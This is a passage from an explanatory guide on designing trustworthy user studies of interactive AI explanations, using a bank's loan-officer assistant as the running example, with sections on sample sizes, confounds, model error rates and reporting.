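Willingness to act is even harder to simulate. Kenny and colleagues found that most of the models gave lower willingness ratings when they described a plan as too much effort, which resembles the comments people made in the original study. But a language model has no debts to repay or job to keep, so its answer is weaker evidence of what Anna will do over the next year than her own answer, which would itself be imperfect evidence.

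### Screening designs before a human study

*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) argues that language models can complement human participants but cannot replace them. Kenny et al. and Hu Fleischhauer et al. also propose using the models only as a complement, with people testing the designs that look promising.

The case for replacing human participants with language models is strongest with simulated users. If the assistant mistakes a simulated Anna's pay rise for her total income, the bank has found a real fault that anyone can confirm from the log. The simulated user doesn't need to resemble a person, as long as a real applicant could plausibly ask the same question. A smooth simulated conversation is much weaker evidence that the assistant works, since real applicants may ask vaguer questions or misunderstand the reply.

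Screening can also improve the human study. Suppose the bank has 12 designs and can afford 240 participants. Testing every design would leave 20 people for each. If language models help eliminate eight designs, the other four get 60 people each, which reduces the margin of error by about 42%.

The bank risks eliminating a design that would have worked well for people and never finding out. The safest reasons to reject a design are faults that someone can verify, such as contradicting the tool output or failing to answer common questions. Rejecting a design because a judge gave it a low rating for actionability is much harder to defend. If the bank uses such ratings, it could include a randomly chosen rejected design in the human study. If people do as well with it as with the designs that passed, the bank has reason to doubt its screening.

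## How do you design a study whose result can be trusted?

The bank can use language models to rule out faulty designs, but it needs to test the remaining ones with people to find out whether they work. Suppose it wants to know whether loan officers make better decisions when they can question the assistant than when they read the same explanations in a fixed report. It could easily run an experiment that can't answer this. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with heatmap explanations, says it would have excluded almost half of its studies if it had required them to report a statistical analysis. It also says that most XAI researchers aren't trained to design experiments with people.

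### The main outcome and the participants

The main outcome here is the share of past loans that an officer judges correctly. If the bank employed officers mainly to catch the model's mistakes, the main outcome would instead be the share of those mistakes that officers overrule.

Before building the test, the bank should ask officers how they would use the assistant. Few researchers do this. Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu (2024), in *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated*, surveyed 53 papers and found that only 17% involved people in both analysing users' needs and evaluating the result.

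The participants should be loan officers, but researchers more often test substitutes, as most of the studies in *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024) did. Studies that paid online crowd workers averaged 764 participants, compared with 56 for those that recruited through personal contacts, campus posters and similar means.

A large sample doesn't make a study's results apply to people who differ from its participants. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, the AI could help because it was more accurate than laypeople. Experienced loan officers might be more accurate than the same AI, in which case following it could make their decisions worse.

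Some substitute participants are clearly unsuitable. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) excluded 18 papers because the participants lacked relevant knowledge, as people with no medical training would if they evaluated predictions of breast cancer.

Technical knowledge can cause the opposite problem. Rong and colleagues warn against testing explanations meant for bank customers only on computer science students, who may already know how such explanations work. Peters and Carman reviewed 220 user studies in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023). In 70.4% of the 152 studies that tested only lay users, they found no evidence that the researchers had asked about participants' technical background.

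Laypeople can still help the bank in a pilot by revealing confusing instructions and software faults. That saves the officers' time for the real test.

### What each comparison isolates

The bank could compare up to six groups. Each row of the table adds or changes one thing.

| Group | What officers see | What a comparison with the row above isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The application | (Starting point) |
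| AI without explanation | The application and the model's recommendation | The effect of the advice |
| Static explanation | The same, plus a fixed report | The effect of the explanations |
| Dashboard | The same explanations, which officers open as they like | The effect of choosing what to look at |
| Fixed Q&A | The dashboard, plus written answers to common questions | The effect of guidance in words |
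| Chat | The dashboard, plus an assistant that answers typed questions | The effect of answers that adapt to the user |

Kruschel and colleagues compared the last two rows. He and colleagues replaced the dashboard with a chat, which changed several things at once.

A group without explanations is essential. Rong and colleagues point out that if researchers only compare explanations with each other, one will always rank best, even if none is better than having no explanation.

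Six groups would need more officers than most banks have. Three are enough to answer the question about conversation: AI without explanation, the static report and the chat. If every officer makes a first decision before seeing the recommendation, those decisions also show how well officers do without AI. If the chat performs best, the bank can run a second study with the dashboard and the fixed Q&A to find out why.

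### What can pass for a benefit of conversation

A chat that answers any what-if question offers more information than a report can, so if its users do better, the extra information may be the reason. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) tested explanations of image-recognition models. Its participants rated two interactive versions as having significantly more information than the static one, even though one of the two let people filter what they saw and some used it to reduce the amount on the screen.

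The bank can limit the difference by controlling what the chat adds. In the heart disease study by Barbu and colleagues, the language model selected which explanation function to run, but the system displayed the result through a template without passing it to the model, so the model couldn't reword or embellish it. If the bank's assistant also explains general concepts, such as what a SHAP value is, the static report should include a guide that explains them too.

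A stricter method is to pair each officer in the static group with one chat user. The officer gets the explanations that the chat user opened for the same loan, in the same order. Both see the same content, but only the chat user chose it.

Pairing matters because different interfaces lead people to different explanations. In the loan experiment, users of the two menu chats opened partial dependence plots an average of 13.5 and 14.1 times, while users of the language-model chat opened them only 3.6 times. The language-model group used what-if queries, counterfactuals and SHAP more. He and colleagues suspect that the menu's fixed order influenced people's choices, since the language-model chat showed its suggested questions in random order. The groups' results may therefore differ because they saw different explanations, not because one group could type freely.

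For the same reason, the bank shouldn't compare officers who opened a counterfactual with those who didn't. An officer who already doubts the model may open more explanations and overrule it more often. To test counterfactuals, the bank would have to decide at random which officers can open them. The main comparison should include everyone assigned to the chat, even those who never typed a question, because some officers will also ignore it after launch.

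Extra time can have a similar effect. An officer who spends six minutes on an application instead of two may notice more in it, whatever the assistant says. In the loan experiment, chat users took much longer than the others, perhaps partly because they had to view at least two kinds of explanation per conversation.

But interaction can also save time. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a complex visual explanation made people take 140% longer to answer questions. Adding interactive arrows to the explanation cut response times by 30% and raised accuracy by 30%.

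Giving every group the same number of minutes per loan would show whether officers use the time better with the chat. Letting them take as long as they like would show whether any improvement is worth the extra minutes. Letting time vary and then comparing only officers who took equally long wouldn't answer the first question, because chat users who finish quickly and report readers who finish slowly are both unusual and probably differ in other ways too.

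Novelty is harder to control. Officers may concentrate more because the chat is new, then lose interest within weeks. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the confidence of people using the language-model chat in their final decisions rose and then fell over the ten loans. The researchers think these users were overconfident at first and then corrected themselves, but fading novelty would produce much the same pattern. The bank could give officers several practice loans, check whether the benefit shrinks during the test, and test them again after a month of normal use.

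### Why the loans must include the model's mistakes

If the model is right about every loan in the test, an officer who follows it blindly gets a perfect score, and an assistant that encourages blind agreement looks excellent. The share of errors, e, can even decide which group wins:

Change in accuracy = (1 − e) × (change when the model is right) + e × (change when the model is wrong)

The loan experiment shows how much this matters. Compared with no explanation, the language-model chat raised accuracy by about 11.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 23.3 points when the AI was wrong. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, the chat would change accuracy as follows:

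| Share of loans the model gets wrong | Effect of the chat on accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | +10 points |
| 10% | +8 points |
| 30% (as in the experiment) | +1 point |
| 50% | −6 points |

The same chat and the same behaviour could therefore produce a success, no effect or a failure, depending on which loans the researchers picked.

People probably behave differently at different error rates. Kruschel and colleagues say the frequent errors in their bike-rental study may have affected how reliable the model seemed and how much people relied on it. They plan to use a more realistic error rate in their full study.

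A study with a realistic error rate may include too few errors to measure whether people catch them. If the bank's model is wrong about 5% of loans, a set of 20 contains only one error. The bank could instead include six errors in the 20, report officers' accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong recommendations, and use the formula to estimate the effect at the real rate. It could also give some officers a set with the real rate, to check whether the extra errors made the other officers more suspicious.

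The AI's errors should also vary. A loan study by He and colleagues used five applicants who deserved a loan and five who didn't. Each set included correct predictions with different levels of confidence and at least one confident mistake. If the bank tested its officers only on obvious mistakes, it would overestimate how many of the AI's mistakes they catch.

### How many officers are enough?

The number depends on the smallest difference that would matter to the bank. Researchers express this as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores within a group. For two equal groups, the approximate rule is:

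n per group = 15.7 / d²

This gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result in a two-sided test at the 5% level if the true difference is d. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power.

Suppose a pilot shows that officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and the bank would pay for the chat if it raised accuracy by five. Then d is 5/12, or 0.42, and the bank needs 91 officers per group. The table shows what other group sizes can achieve with the same standard deviation.

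| People per group | Smallest d detectable with 80% power | In points of accuracy | Chance of detecting d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.86 | 10.4 | 16% |
| 53 | 0.54 | 6.5 | 34% |
| 61 | 0.51 | 6.1 | 38% |
| 175 | 0.30 | 3.6 | 80% |

The group sizes in the first three rows are close to those in the studies by Kruschel and colleagues, Mindlin and colleagues, and He and colleagues. If the true effect of a chat were 0.3, a study with 21 people per group would fail to detect it about five times out of six.

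If such a study finds no significant difference, it rules out only large effects. Even if the two groups had the same average, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.6 to +0.6, or seven points of accuracy in either direction. To conclude that the chat and the report are equally good for practical purposes, the bank would have to choose a margin in advance, such as three points, and show that the whole interval lies within it. That would take at least 123 officers per group, even if the averages were identical.

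Small studies are also misleading when they do find an effect. With 21 people per group, a difference is significant only if the observed effect size (d) is about 0.6 or more. If the true effect is 0.3, any significant result in the right direction will be at least twice the true size.

Researchers rarely explain their sample sizes. Peters and Carman found no power analysis in 88.1% of 126 quantitative studies. Of all 220 studies they reviewed, 68.2% drew conclusions about users or people in general, and most of these gave no reason for their sample size. In the review by Rong and colleagues, studies that gave each person only one condition averaged about 350 participants. The bank can't just copy that number, because the right sample size depends on the difference it wants to detect.

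The bank can use fewer officers if it adjusts for their accuracy before they saw the advice. If accuracy before and after the advice has a correlation of 0.5, this adjustment removes a quarter of the variance, so 68 officers per group would be enough instead of 91. The bank would also need fewer officers if each one judged more loans, because luck would affect individual scores less, though tired officers may become careless.

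### One decision or two, one system or both

The bank can calculate RAIR and RSR only if officers decide both before and after seeing the advice. That design suits a bank whose officers will also decide first in their normal work.

If officers will normally see the recommendation immediately, the test should show it immediately too. The bank then needs a separate group without AI, but it can still compare how often each group is correct on cases the model gets right and on cases it gets wrong.

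The bank also has to choose whether each officer uses one system or both. About 55% of the studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed gave each participant one condition, and about 30% gave each participant all of them. Having each officer use both requires fewer officers because each serves as their own comparison. If officers' scores with the two systems have a correlation of 0.5, the bank needs 7.85/d² officers in total, which is 46 instead of 182 for a difference of five points.

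The drawback of having each participant use both systems is carry-over, where using the first system affects performance with the second. *ReLay* (2026), which compared static and interactive plain-language summaries, always gave participants the static version first, on the reasoning that talking to a language model might teach skills that improve later performance with static text, while reading static text was less likely to help with the chat.

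Putting the interactive version second prevents one problem, but anything else that changes during the session can then look like an effect of the chat. Scores rose by 0.70 when people switched to the interactive version. They hadn't improved steadily before the switch, which is good evidence against gradual learning, but a burst of interest in something new could still explain the rise.

Rong and colleagues recommend randomizing the order of the conditions. This balances the effects of practice and tiredness, but not carry-over that works in only one direction. Suppose the chat raises accuracy by six points, and officers keep three of those points when they move on to the report. Half of the officers use the report second, so the average accuracy with the report rises by 1.5 points and the chat's measured advantage falls to 4.5.

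The bank should give each officer only one system if it has enough officers. Otherwise, it can randomise the order in which each officer uses the systems, leave a week between sessions, and check whether the results from the first session alone lead to the same conclusion.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before collecting data, the bank should publicly register its hypotheses, main outcome, sample size, rules for excluding participants and statistical test. This prevents it from later choosing whichever analysis makes the chat look best. The test should use the officer as the unit of analysis, because 20 decisions by one officer are not independent in the way that decisions by 20 different officers are.

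Excluding people after the bank has assigned them to groups requires particular care. He et al. recruited 352 people for their first four groups and excluded 107 who failed an attention check or had missing data. The researchers kept recruiting until they had enough valid participants, so the almost equal sizes of the remaining groups don't show that the exclusions were balanced.

Suppose the bank assigns 100 people to the chat and 100 to the report, and neither system has any effect. In each group, 60 people are careful and get 70% of loans right, while 40 are careless and get 55% right. The chat takes longer, so all 40 careless people in that group fail the attention checks, but only 15 fail in the report group. After the bank excludes everyone who failed, the chat group averages 70% and the report group 65.6%. To guard against this, the bank can put attention checks before the random assignment,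 report exclusions for each group, and repeat the analysis with everyone who finished.

Payment can also affect the groups differently. He and colleagues paid everyone £4 for an estimated 30 minutes, plus a small bonus. At each group's average completion time, the £4 came to almost £11 an hour for people without explanations but less than £4 an hour for people with the language-model chat, who therefore had the most reason to rush. The bank should test officers during paid working hours and base any bonus on the main outcome.

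Each additional outcome raises the chance of a false positive. If the chat had no effect on any of 20 unrelated measures, the chance that at least one showed a significant difference at the 5% level would still be 64%. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With four tests, the threshold falls to 1.25% and the 15.7 in the sample-size rule rises to about 22.3, so the bank would need 129 officers per group instead of 91. The bank would need fewer officers if it named one main outcome and treated results on the others as suggestions for later studies.

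### A reporting checklist

Rong and colleagues list what authors of user studies should report. Lago and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration, propose a card that describes an explanation method's intended use, limitations and validation. For a study of an interactive explanation, a short list would be:

- **Purpose:** the decision the explanation should improve, the main outcome, and the smallest difference that would matter.
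- **Participants:** how the researchers recruited and paid them, what they knew about the subject and about AI, and how they differ from the intended users.
- **Groups:** what each group saw, and how many people the researchers assigned, excluded and analysed in each.
- **System:** the prediction model, the explanation methods and their known failures, and the exact version and instructions of any language model.
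- **Cases:** how the researchers chose them, and the model's error rate in the test and in normal use.
- **Procedure:** whether people decided before seeing the advice, and in what order they used the systems.
- **Use:** how long each group took, what people asked, and which explanations they opened.
- **Results:** every outcome measured, with confidence intervals, and accuracy reported separately for the model's right and wrong outputs.
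- **Plan:** the registered analysis, and any departure from it.
- **Scope:** the people and tasks the conclusion covers, in wording such as "these loan officers decided" instead of "users decide".
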